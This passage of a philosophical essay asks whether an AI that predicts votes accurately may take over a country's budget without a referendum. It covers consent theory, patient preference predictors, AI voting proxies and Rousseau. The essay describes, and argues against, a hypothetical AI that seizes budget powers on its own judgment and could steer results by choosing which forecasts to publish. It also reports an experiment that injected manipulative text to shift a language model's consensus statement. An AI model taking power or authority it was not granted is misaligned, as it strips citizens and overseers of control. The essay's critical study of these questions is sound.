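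Voting also gives no single citizen the last say. Someone who votes no and loses must still live under the AI's budget. In an election, sovereignty can mean at most that each person has an equal part in a decision the voters make together. That is less control than a man has over his own dinner, but under the AI's forecast, all 40 million adults, including those who would have said yes, have no part in the decision.

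### A predictor that is never wrong

To separate these objections from doubts about accuracy, suppose the AI cannot make mistakes. It keeps a sealed list of how every adult would vote on any question. Whenever officials have held a vote and compared the ballots with the list, every ballot has matched. The list now shows 23.2 million people in favour of the AI's budget powers and 16.8 million against, so holding the vote would seem to add nothing.

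Other normative powers, such as promising and marrying, suggest that consent has to be given even when it is certain to come. A man who is certain to promise his friend $100 tomorrow owes her nothing today. If they never meet and so he never promises, he will never owe her the money, even though he would have promised it. Likewise, a couple who are certain to marry on Saturday are not married on Friday. A defender of the AI could reply that weddings need a ceremony because the law needs a clear record and a date. That explanation doesn't cover informal promises, which need no witness or document but still have to be made.

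The AI also still chooses which question to look up on the list, and when. It might look up a ten-year term in a month when its hospitals are doing well, although voters who had campaigned for a ballot would have insisted on two years. Even if every decision matches what voters would have chosen, it takes effect because the AI chose to follow the list, and the AI could stop following it. Rousseau claimed that nobody can represent another person's will, and people who agree with him would say that the list only describes the wills of 40 million people.

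This will not persuade someone who cares only about outcomes, since the country gets the same budget either way. The two sides disagree about whether it matters in itself who decides, and Enoch does not settle the question. He allows that sovereignty might matter only because having the last say generally helps people live by their own commitments. If so, a perfect predictor that protected those commitments might make sovereignty unnecessary. But if sovereignty matters for its own sake, even a perfect predictor could not replace it.

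Stone challenges this view more directly by imagining moral superbeings who know all the relevant facts, know what reason and justice require, and always want to do it. She argues that consent would make no difference among them. If there were good reason for one of them to cross another's land, both would know it, and the owner's permission would add nothing. Stone concludes that consent and promising exist to help ordinary people deal with uncertainty about what they ought to do. If she is right, perhaps a machine that knows enough could make consent obsolete.

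But the AI's list shows how people would vote. Unlike Stone's superbeings, who know what is right but cannot see the future, the AI may be unable to tell whether people ought to hand over the budget. The citizens are as uncertain about that as before. On Stone's account, consent exists to resolve this sort of uncertainty, so her argument does not justify skipping the vote.

The online essay *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* argues that a superintelligence might predict a person's decisions better than she can and still be unable to make them for her. If it showed her a proof that she was about to vote yes, she could vote no, and the proof would be wrong. So a perfect predictor may have to hide its forecasts from anyone determined to defy them.

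A forecast for a whole country is easier to publish, because the AI can allow for people's reactions to it. Suppose support starts at 70 percent and falls by 2 points for every 10 points of support the AI announces. If it announces 70 percent, only 56 percent vote yes. An accurate announcement p has to satisfy p = 70 − 0.2p, which gives about 58.3 percent. But if people prefer to join the winning side, more than one announcement might come true, say 35 percent and 65 percent. The AI would then decide the result by choosing which to publish. Commenters on the essay similarly argue that whoever can predict how a person will respond to each input, and can also choose the inputs, can largely determine what she does. The essay's author replies that someone under such strong manipulation is no longer really there to decide, but this does little to ease the concern about the AI.

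### The colleague who wants to be asked

Enoch reports a case from unpublished work by Pallikkathayil, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, that shows how a correct prediction that someone would say yes can mislead. A colleague is away, and you want to borrow a book from his office. He would gladly agree if you asked, but he will resent it if you take the book without asking.

The colleague does not mind lending the book, but he wants to be the one who lends it, and these two attitudes are consistent. A forecast of his answer to "May I borrow this?" covers only the first. To learn the second, you would have to predict how he feels about your taking the book based on a forecast.

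The AI might predict that 58 percent of people would vote to give it the budget, but that only 20 percent would vote to let it take the budget without a referendum. By its own standard, the AI would then have to hold the referendum. This test is useful because it can refute the AI's claim without any theory of normative powers.

The test helps less if the second forecast is also 58 percent. Some people lend books freely and do not care whether anyone asks, and a whole country could feel that way about budgets. Resentment is then no reason to object on behalf of people who feel none. Someone who thinks consent is a power would still object, because predicting that people would waive the vote does not amount to a waiver, just as predicting a yes does not amount to a yes. The colleague's case makes that position more appealing but does not prove it.

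### If consent is a state of mind

So far the argument has assumed that people consent by doing something that others can observe. Some philosophers deny this. Heidi Hurd holds that consent is a mental state, the intention that another person do the act in question. Larry Alexander agrees that consent is mental but doubts that anyone can intend another person's act. He points out that people who give permission are often relieved when the other person does not use it. In his account, to consent is to give up one's moral complaint about the act. Bolinger compares the two accounts.

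If either of them is right, saying yes only reports a consent that already exists, and a machine that read minds accurately could find that consent without waiting for the report. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo argues that full consent requires not only the right state of mind in the giver but also sensitivity to it in the receiver, though no communication between them. An AI that read people's attitudes and acted only on what it found might meet both conditions. This kind of account is the most serious rival to the view that people have to express their consent.

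Alexander's account would help the AI only with people who already have the attitude. Suppose a woman has followed the budget debate for a year and has decided that she would have no complaint if the AI took over. On this account she may already have consented, and an accurate reading could detect it. Her neighbour has never thought about the matter. The AI correctly predicts that he would say yes after ten minutes' thought, but he is only disposed to consent. He has not formed an intention or given up any complaint, so there is no consent for the AI to detect.

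A consent forecast counts both neighbours towards the 58 percent. If only 15 percent of adults have made up their minds in favour, the AI can detect at most 6 million consents, and the other 17.2 million are predictions. The AI would also have to identify the right attitude, because approval of the policy is not enough. The woman may think that an AI would set better budgets and still feel wronged if it seized them.

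Mental states change, too. If consent is an attitude, a citizen who comes to regret hers may no longer consent, even if she tells nobody. An AI that based its power on reading minds would have to keep reading them and give up the budget on the day support fell below half. Majority support in one month would not justify a ten-year term. A vote for a fixed term avoids this difficulty because it records a decision that people made on a particular day.

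Critics of the view that consent is a mental state say that speaking or signing completes the consent, rather than just announcing it. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, notes that those who treat consent as mental have trouble explaining how a private thought gives anyone else a new permission, while those who treat it as communication have trouble with mistakes, such as ticking the wrong box. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that more than one of these kinds of consent can turn prohibitions into permissions. That leaves room for the view that a private attitude might be enough between close friends, while a transfer of public power needs a public act.

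### Justified in general, legitimate towards someone

On the mental account, a ruler could also produce the attitudes it then reads. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, makes this objection to sociologists who follow Max Weber in calling a state legitimate when its subjects believe in it. If belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. Hurd and Alexander could answer that consent obtained this way is defective. But then an AI that reads minds would also have to show how people came to think as they do, and it may itself have influenced their thinking.

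Simmons distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying a type of state means showing that having one is morally acceptable and better than having no state. He uses "legitimacy" to mean a particular state's right to impose duties on a particular person, to have her obey and to force her if she does not. This is stricter than using the word only for a permission to coerce, which by itself gives nobody a duty to obey. Simmons compares states with businesses. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and good to its customers, but this does not give it a right to sign up a stranger and bill her. It would need to have dealt with her in some way that creates such a right. Following John Locke, Simmons thinks that for states this normally requires her free consent.

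In the budget example, a good record in running hospitals might help to justify having an AI in government, but it would not show that the AI may tax any particular citizen. The forecast does not show this either. It is more personal evidence than the AI's competence because it concerns what this citizen would choose, but she and the AI have still had no dealings over the budget. Simmons thinks people's actual choices matter even when confused or unwise, and that appeals to what people ought to choose have a different moral force.

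The AI could reply that, by Simmons's demanding standard, it may be no worse off than many elected parliaments. Most people never agreed to live under the state they were born into. Even if the country held the referendum and 58 percent said yes, the 16.8 million who said no would not have consented to the AI's rule, unless they had earlier agreed to accept majority decisions. Simmons could accept this and conclude that many governments lack a right to rule. Someone who thinks elections give governments that right needs an objection to the AI that rests on a less demanding standard, such as Enoch's complaint that the governed have no say.

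### When refusing would be wrong

Estlund, who asked would-be rulers what gave them the right to rule, also thinks that people can sometimes come under authority without agreeing to it. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), he notes that consent does not always count, since an agreement made under threat is void, and asks why a refusal should always count, however wrong it is.

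In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. If authority always required consent, Joe would have escaped her authority by behaving badly. Estlund thinks Joe's refusal is void and that Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. On this view, Joe should obey even when she makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when he rightly thinks water is more urgent. Estlund calls this normative consent, and it depends on what a person would be wrong to refuse.

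Estlund does not treat every wrongful refusal of consent as void. It may be wrong to refuse to lend your car to a friend who has often lent you his, but the friend is still not allowed to take it. A refusal of sex is always effective, whatever the reasons for it. Estlund admits that he has no general rule for deciding which wrongful refusals are void.

He also argues that if a person would come under the authority whether she said yes or no, offering her the choice would make no moral difference. This argument removes the need for both a vote and a forecast, because what matters is whether citizens would be wrong to refuse. They might be wrong to refuse even if only 5 percent would agree, and within their rights to refuse even if 58 percent would. An AI that relied on this argument would have to argue about citizens' duties, and its record of predicting votes would not help.

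The argument about duties seems weak for a ten-year budget. The flight attendant has relevant training and people are dying, whereas a country with a working parliament has time to hold a referendum, and a citizen can reasonably prefer that elected people set her taxes. It might be wrong to refuse the AI temporary control during a banking collapse, if there were only hours to act and parliament could not meet. Enoch doubts that even this case would depend on hypothetical consent. He thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument, because whatever makes it wrong to refuse may create the authority directly. Estlund replies that the emergency gives people a duty to consent, and that this duty puts them under authority. He denies that the emergency must therefore be enough to create authority on its own.

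Estlund says that a void refusal puts someone under a duty to obey but does not permit anyone to interfere with her person or property. If he is right, a citizen who refused to pay the emergency tax would be doing wrong, but the AI would still need some other justification for taking the money from her account.

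## The view that accurate prediction may sometimes stand in for consent

People who hold the middle view think that predicted assent can be good enough in some cases where people lack the capacity or time to decide for themselves, and that the reasons it is good enough also limit its use. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important medical decision is due. Somebody else has to decide for them, usually by predicting what they would have chosen. Some writers on democracy want software to make similar predictions for citizens who have no time to vote on every question.

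### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient, should choose as the patient would if she were able. A husband may think that tube feeding is pointless, but under this standard he should ask for it if his wife would have wanted it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the right decision is the one she would have made. Better predictions help answer the factual question but cannot establish the moral claim.

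Surrogates should use substituted judgment only when they lack better evidence of what the patient wants. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of priority. A patient who can decide does so. If she cannot, the surrogate follows wishes she expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a written record of how she wants doctors to treat her if she loses capacity. Without such wishes, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and works out what she would presumably have wanted. If nobody knows anything about her values, the surrogate chooses what is best for her.

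Surrogates are not very good at predicting which treatments patients would want. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, 151 situations in all, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. In one situation, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after some months the doctor thinks the patient is unlikely to wake. The patient was asked whether the doctor should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, while tossing a coin would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either.

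*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71 percent across studies, with a range from 33 to 100 percent. One small study it lists, with 50 pairs, did link earlier discussion to better predictions.

Hospitals still let relatives decide for patients who cannot. If only accuracy mattered, a hospital could replace a husband who predicted his wife's choices correctly 60 percent of the time with a neighbour who did so 70 percent of the time. Most people would object, which suggests that a husband's authority depends partly on something else, such as his place in his wife's life or her wish that he decide.

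### Predicting patients from data

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a very crude rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule contained no information about the individual patient. In scenarios from the earlier studies that gave enough detail to apply it, the rule matched patients' answers in 78.5 percent of cases. Surrogates, who were close to the patients, were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

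In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, sex, religion, education and so on. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Rid and Wendler suggested that doctors and relatives could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, or as a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects. They also considered a strong default, which would give way only to a compelling reason to think the prediction goes against the patient's values. A surrogate who disagreed with the estimate would then have to prove their case, whereas an estimate used as an aid to discussion would only be evidence for them to consider.

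*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more individual version, called the P4. It would be a large language model further trained on one person's medical records, questionnaire answers, emails and perhaps social media posts. The paper describes S, a married woman of 26 who has been in a vegetative state for six months. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on population data might find that most young women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it. The P4 would also estimate how sure she was and how far she would want her family to decide.

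*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. That is only slightly above the 68 percent in the 2006 review. Such a figure is also hard to judge without knowing how opinion divides, because if 65 percent of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts yes will be right 65 percent of the time.

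By April 2026, the P4's developers had not finished and formally tested a full version of their design. In a reply to their critics published that month, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept that any such test has to be indirect. Researchers can compare predictions with what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, but they cannot ask a patient who has lost capacity. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never answer, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants.

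The AI in the budget example cannot plead this difficulty, because the people whose votes it predicts are able to answer.

### The patient's own reasons

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They would count it as strong evidence that he would refuse antibiotics if 90 percent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in his condition. He may, of course, belong to the other 10 percent. But critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin would object even if the prediction were correct, because his ancestry and his degree would not be his reasons for refusing. On a strong version of this view, a decision made for him should draw only on considerations he would have taken into account himself.

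*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* connects the objection with what lawyers call naked statistical evidence. Suppose 90 of the 100 people at a concert climbed the fence without paying. A court would not normally make a woman pay damages just because she was in the audience, even though doing so would be right nine times out of ten. It would want evidence about her in particular.

Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised model can supply such evidence. It might point to a 1990 email in which the patient described a friend's father who had had a stroke and said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His relatives could then decide how much weight to give the email. Earp and colleagues also accuse the critics of a double standard. They argue that few people would complain that a relative fails to respect a patient by correctly reporting what he recently said he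 wanted, even if the relative doesn't understand why he wanted it.

But a relative who does this is passing on a wish the patient expressed. We can respect an expressed wish without knowing the reasons for it, since the person has told us what to do. A model that infers a wish from emails about other people's illnesses has no such instruction, so the comparison does not show that its inference deserves the same respect.

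The P4 may also be less personal than its name suggests. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped develop the Swiss predictor, warned that a language model could fall back on the opinions most common in its general training data, even after extra training on a patient's own writing. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem for experiments to settle. If it persists, it will harm people with unusual views most. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model that mostly reflects other people's preferences could wrongly predict that a Black or Hispanic patient would refuse resuscitation.

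The AI's 58 percent is a claim about a share of the population, and statistics about groups are the right kind of evidence for that. The objection to group statistics does apply, however, when one citizen receives her tax bill and asks when she agreed to it, because the AI can answer only that people like her would probably have voted yes.

Another critic, Jakob Mainz, points out that patients may care how others work out their wishes, as well as which treatment they get. A woman might not want a computer to infer her wishes from her age and income, or from things she posted at 19. Earp and colleagues answer that hospitals should ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, which data it may use, and how much weight it should get relative to their family's opinion. They cite a finding that only 21.8 percent of patients still prioritized involving their family after learning how often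 surrogates do not know what patients want.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for patients as their surrogates. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should still determine how decisions are made. Some also feared that predictors would be used to deny patients expensive care. This fear resembles the objection to self-certification, because a hospital that saves money by stopping treatment has a conflict of interest when it certifies that the patient would have wanted to stop.

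Even supporters of the P4 agree that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than satisfying her preferences. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, a patient makes a decision about her treatment as well as leaving clues about what she would decide. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes that AI prediction looks futile to anyone who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, but that a relative's prediction should look equally futile to them.

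Funer and Hempeler want to put more effort into helping people write directives, so that fewer patients need a prediction. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could help by drafting a directive for a patient to correct and approve while she still has capacity. This seems better than using a P4 to predict her wishes after she has lost capacity, because she can still correct any mistakes and the final document is her own.

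### Software that votes for its owner

In politics, the proposals are for people who can speak for themselves but cannot follow every issue. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy," in which every citizen would have a software agent that learns her views and helps her take part in decisions about single policies, perhaps by voting on her behalf. Today, by contrast, voters choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, and few voters like everything in any one bundle.

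Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis at Toulouse, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes a test of this idea that he published with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi in 2024. It used an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the candidates' programmes. For example, a participant might choose between investing in renewable energy and strengthening a subsidised pharmacy scheme. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, together with details such as political leaning, age, sex, education and home city. The models then predicted the choices of the other half.

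The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, and several others about 70 percent. The researchers compared them with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's proposals over a rival's, the rule had predicted this 71 percent of the time, and every model had predicted it at least 80 percent of the time. The models were also right in 65 to 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

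The models helped estimate the whole group's views from a small sample. The researchers measured how often the 267 participants chose each proposal when it was on offer. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation between proposals. When the researchers added a model's predictions for some of the other participants, that share rose to about 75 percent.

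These are good results for such thin data, but in the main test the models were given only demographic details about the people whose choices they predicted, so they were nothing like digital twins. Two left-wing 26-year-old men with master's degrees, both living in Rio de Janeiro, would get identical predictions. The complaint about group statistics in medicine therefore applies here too. If a citizen's proxy worked this way, their vote would depend on what similar people think.

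The models were also more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives, and for graduates than for non-graduates. Uneven accuracy can change the result of a vote. Suppose that 58 percent of adults favour the AI's budget powers and 42 percent oppose them, and that proxies voting in a referendum are right for 65 percent of supporters and 85 percent of opponents. The proxies would cast yes votes for 37.7 percent of adults correctly (0.65 × 58) and for another 6.3 percent wrongly (0.15 × 42). With only 44 percent voting yes, the majority would lose, even though the proxies had voted correctly for about 73 percent of adults.

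In the last chapter of his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero argues that we should ask for whom a twin is accurate and under which political conditions. He expects people with political or economic interests to try to influence the twins. In another experiment, he showed how they might do it by inserting manipulative text among the opinions that a language model was turning into a consensus statement. The statement's overall position changed in 57.9 percent of cases, which his best defences reduced to 20.2 percent. He also worries that citizens who trust their twins will stop trying to understand what they are voting on, and that an authoritarian government could use the twins' detailed political profiles to control people. He concludes that autonomous AI should not make political decisions. He thinks citizens should control their own twins, and that if this proves too hard to do safely, researchers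 could model elected representatives from public records instead.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) is much more hopeful. Each citizen would have an AI agent that reads every bill and votes on it according to that citizen's views. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and could step in to vote themselves. Lavi worries most that somebody with a great deal of power would have to set up the system and then step aside. Lavi calls this almost paradoxical but defends the proposal as a kind of Pascal's wager, since a system that nobody develops has no chance of being used. The AI in the budget example is close to what Lavi fears, a central organiser that keeps the power.

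In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe how an AI proxy might decide when to consult its owner. It would need to ask her only when her past votes and conversations don't make her position clear. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check with her, which would teach it her views and show her how far to trust it. People who dislike mistakes could tell their proxies to ask more often. Schneier and Sanders think proxies that give advice could arrive fairly soon, but they consider proxies that cast votes far more speculative. They worry that people, who form their political views partly by arguing with one another, might lose their convictions if they left the arguing to machines.

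They also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. None of these groups could authorise a proxy, so the proxy would be more like a surrogate deciding for an unconscious patient than an agent acting for a client.

### When a prediction can take the place of a yes

A doctor may act on a prediction of what a patient would want when nobody can ask the patient and waiting would harm him. If a man's delirium will probably clear by morning and his operation can wait until then, the surgeon should wait and ask him, however good the prediction is. That justification doesn't apply to a voting proxy whose owner is only busy, so the proxy needs her authorisation instead.

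Both kinds of substitution are easier to defend when the decision is specific, because a specific decision is easier to predict and a mistake about it does less damage elsewhere. The Swiss researchers predicted an answer about resuscitation, which is much narrower than ten years of medical care. Substitution is also easier to defend when the person can object later. A prediction that a patient would refuse life support needs stronger evidence than a prediction that she would accept a transfusion, because she can refuse further treatment if she wakes up but cannot object if doctors have let her die.

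| Condition | Unconscious patient | Authorised voting proxy | AI that takes over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ask the person | Yes | No, but she chose this arrangement | No, all 40 million adults could vote |
| Waiting would do serious harm | Yes, in an emergency | Seldom | No, parliament can set the next budget |
| The decision is specific | Usually a single treatment | The kinds of question she selects | No, it covers ten years of taxes and spending |
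| The person can object later or has authorised the proxy | Yes, if she recovers or left a directive | Yes, she can overrule or dismiss it | No, nobody authorised it and the term is fixed |

The AI fails every test in the table, and its lack of authorisation is the hardest failure to repair with better forecasting. Suppose a woman authorises a proxy in January to vote for her on local transport, and by June it has cast 40 votes that she never looked at. The proxy relied on a prediction for each vote, but its right to vote came from her authorisation in January. A different proxy that she had never heard of might predict her views just as well, and might even predict correctly that she would have authorised it. It would still be using her vote without permission. If someone argued that the prediction about authorisation gave it permission, we could ask who had allowed it to act on that prediction.

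Medicine is a harder case for this argument, because many patients never appoint a surrogate. In those cases the law usually names the next of kin, and doctors or a court can challenge the surrogate if he seems to be acting against the patient's wishes. The AI has no authorisation from the citizens or the law, and it alone judges whether its prediction is good enough.

An AI could seek authorisation by standing for election. Gudiño-Rosero mentions an "AI mayor" that did so in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, and received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. It had to win before it could govern, whatever its supporters had forecast.

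A defender of the AI might imagine that all 40 million adults had already authorised proxies to vote on budget questions, and that the proxies then cast 23.2 million votes for the AI's plan. This would be a much better claim than a forecast alone. But permission to vote on budgets may not include permission to give up control of them for ten years, just as a lawyer authorised to negotiate a client's rent cannot sell her house. Citizens would need to have authorised that kind of decision and had time to overrule their proxies before it took effect. It would also matter who ran the proxies, because if the AI did, it would be casting the votes that gave it power.

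On the middle view, an accurate prediction might stand in for consent in some emergencies. Suppose a cyberattack on a Friday night cuts off the ministers and parliament until Monday, and pensions are due on Saturday. The AI predicts that 95 percent of people would want it to pay the pensions at last month's rates, and it does so. The prediction might be enough here because nobody could ask the public in time, a delay would hurt people, the decision is narrow, and parliament can approve or correct the payments on Monday. Even so, the country would have done better to pass a law beforehand setting out what the AI may do in such a case, much as a patient can write a directive before an operation.

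## Whether claims about the general will and a party's insight could be tested

Some older claims to know the popular will could be tested by a vote, although the case for the AI's forecast rests partly on the assumption that they could not. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, whom critics often blame for such claims, wanted citizens to settle them by voting. The Bolsheviks, who claimed to lead Russia's workers and peasants, let an election go ahead in 1917, lost it and kept power.

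### What Rousseau wanted citizens to vote on

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguishes the general will from the will of all. The will of all is the sum of what people want for themselves, whereas the general will concerns only their common interest. He describes the general will roughly as what remains when the pluses and minuses of private wishes cancel. Suppose the fishermen, shopkeepers and farmers of a port have to pay for a sea wall, and each group wants the other two to pay. Their demands for exemption cancel out, but all three still want the wall, which leaves a plan in which everyone pays a fair share.

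Rousseau thinks a new people needs a legislator to draft its laws, ideally a superior intelligence that understands all human passions and feels none of them. But even this legislator may only propose laws. Until the people have voted freely, Rousseau writes, there can be no assurance that one person's will agrees with the general will. He praises the decemvirs, the ten officials who drew up laws for early Rome, for telling the Romans that no proposal could become law without their consent.

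In a later chapter, *Voting*, Rousseau says the assembly asks each citizen whether a proposal agrees with the general will, not whether he likes it. Each citizen gives his opinion by voting, and counting the votes determines the answer. If a citizen loses, he learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau adds that if his opinion had won, he would have got the opposite of what he really willed, and would not have been free.

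In Rousseau's theory, an outvoted citizen is much like a forecaster whose prediction has failed, because a count showed that each was wrong about the popular will. On this point the theory is easier to test than its reputation suggests.

However, Rousseau also gives a ruler who loses a vote several excuses. He says the count shows the general will only while the majority still cares about the common interest. Factions may vote for their own advantage, fear and flattery may turn a vote into acclamation, and others may deceive the people. Any of these can happen, but Rousseau does not appoint anyone to decide whether it has, so the ruler could blame factions and quote him in support.

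### Silence, deputies and a ten-year term

Rousseau accepts that a ruler's commands can pass for the general will without a vote if the people are free to oppose them and do not. The AI might appeal to this if a month passed without protests after it took over the budget. But the lack of protest would count as consent only if people could have protested safely. Rousseau later describes rulers who ban assemblies in the name of public order and then treat the silence as support. His example is again the decemvirs, who got their term extended for a second year and then tried to keep power by forbidding the people to assemble.

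Rousseau's remedy was to hold assemblies on dates fixed by law, so that no ruler had to call them. Each would open with two votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to keep the people now running it. The AI in the budget example avoids the second vote, which Rousseau wanted held regularly, however sure the rulers were of the answer.

Rousseau denies that anyone can represent another person's will. A will, he says, is "either the same, or other", with nothing in between. He therefore calls elected deputies the people's stewards rather than their representatives, and holds that a law is void unless the people have ratified it in person. He thinks the English are free only while they are electing members of Parliament. If voters cannot hand their will to a deputy they chose, an AI can hardly exercise it just because it predicts them well.

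Rousseau does let others act for the people in carrying out the laws, so he might accept an AI that paid benefits under rules the citizens had passed. Deciding what everyone must pay in tax for ten years is harder to count as carrying out the laws.

Even a real referendum might not have satisfied Rousseau. He holds that a law must concern citizens in general and cannot name anyone. The people can decide by law to have a monarchy, but choosing the king is an act of government. A vote to give the budget to one particular AI would also be an appointment, and he thinks the people may dismiss appointees whenever they like. He calls it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, so he would probably reject a fixed ten-year term. In *Voting* he also suggests that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, although a majority of one is enough when the matter is urgent.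 The budget question is grave and not urgent, so 58 percent would probably be too low.

### If votes are evidence about the general will

Rousseau does not really explain why counting opinions should reveal the general will. In 1988 the political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld proposed an explanation based on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and contemporary of Rousseau. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. If members vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty.

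Suppose there are 1,001 voters, each with a 0.51 chance of being right. On average 510.5 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of about 15.8, and a correct majority needs at least 501. The exact probability is the sum

P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.51^k × 0.49^(1001 − k), for k from 501 to 1,001,

which is about 0.74. So voters who are each barely better than a coin produce a correct majority about 74 percent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is 58 percent, and with 10,001 it is 98 percent. But if each voter's chance of being right is 0.49, a majority of 1,001 will be right only 26 percent of the time, and adding voters makes the result worse.

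On Grofman and Feld's reading, this also explains why Rousseau feared factions. If the 1,001 voters form 11 blocks of 91, and each block copies a leader who is right with probability 0.51, there are in effect only 11 voters, and the majority's chance of being right falls from 74 to about 53 percent.

Estlund accepts the main idea in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) but explains the trouble with factions differently. He thinks their members answer the wrong question. They judge whether a proposal serves the faction, while most citizens judge whether it serves the whole society. Votes on different questions do not pool voters' knowledge, however many votes there are. Estlund also denies that Rousseau wanted citizens to stop discussing politics. He thinks deferring to others is harmful, but information from them may make a voter more likely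 to be right.

Estlund's point creates a problem for presenting an AI's 58 percent as the general will, because the AI predicts how people would vote, whatever their reasons. If many would vote yes because they expect shorter hospital queues for themselves, their votes are not judgments about the common interest, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust the total.

Suppose, though, that everyone would answer the right question. On the reading of Rousseau most favorable to the AI, votes matter only as evidence, so a perfect forecast of the majority's answer is as good as the majority's answer itself, and both are right 74 percent of the time. A forecaster who predicts the majority's answer correctly nine times in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to whether the majority is right, would be right about 69 percent of the time (0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1).

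The philosopher Jason Wyckoff rejects it in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011). He argues that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not just strong evidence of it. Voters then have no separate right answer to approach, so the theorem does not apply. If Wyckoff is right, a forecast made before the vote cannot report the general will on the question, because the vote has not yet settled what it is.

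Scholars still disagree about whether Rousseau thought the general will exists before a vote, and his remarks point both ways. He says that citizens find the general will by counting votes, which suggests that it already exists, but he also rejects any law the people have not voted on. On either reading, he would reject the AI's forecast as a basis for its power. He thought a ruler's will could agree with the general will for long only by chance. A long record of accurate forecasts would not settle that doubt, because it would show that the AI knew what people wanted, but not that it would keep wanting the same thing.

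### People's "real" selves

In a notorious sentence of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau writes that the rest of the body politic will compel a citizen who refuses to obey the general will, which means only that he will be "forced to be free". Rousseau was thinking of a citizen who enjoys the protection of the laws but will not do his share, and he thought that equal laws kept everyone from depending on a master. Berlin still thought the idea was dangerous.

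Todorovic notes in a thesis at Central European University that Berlin saw only two short steps from self-government to forced freedom. The first is to say that the self which governs is the real and rational one. The second is to impose that self on the one people actually have.

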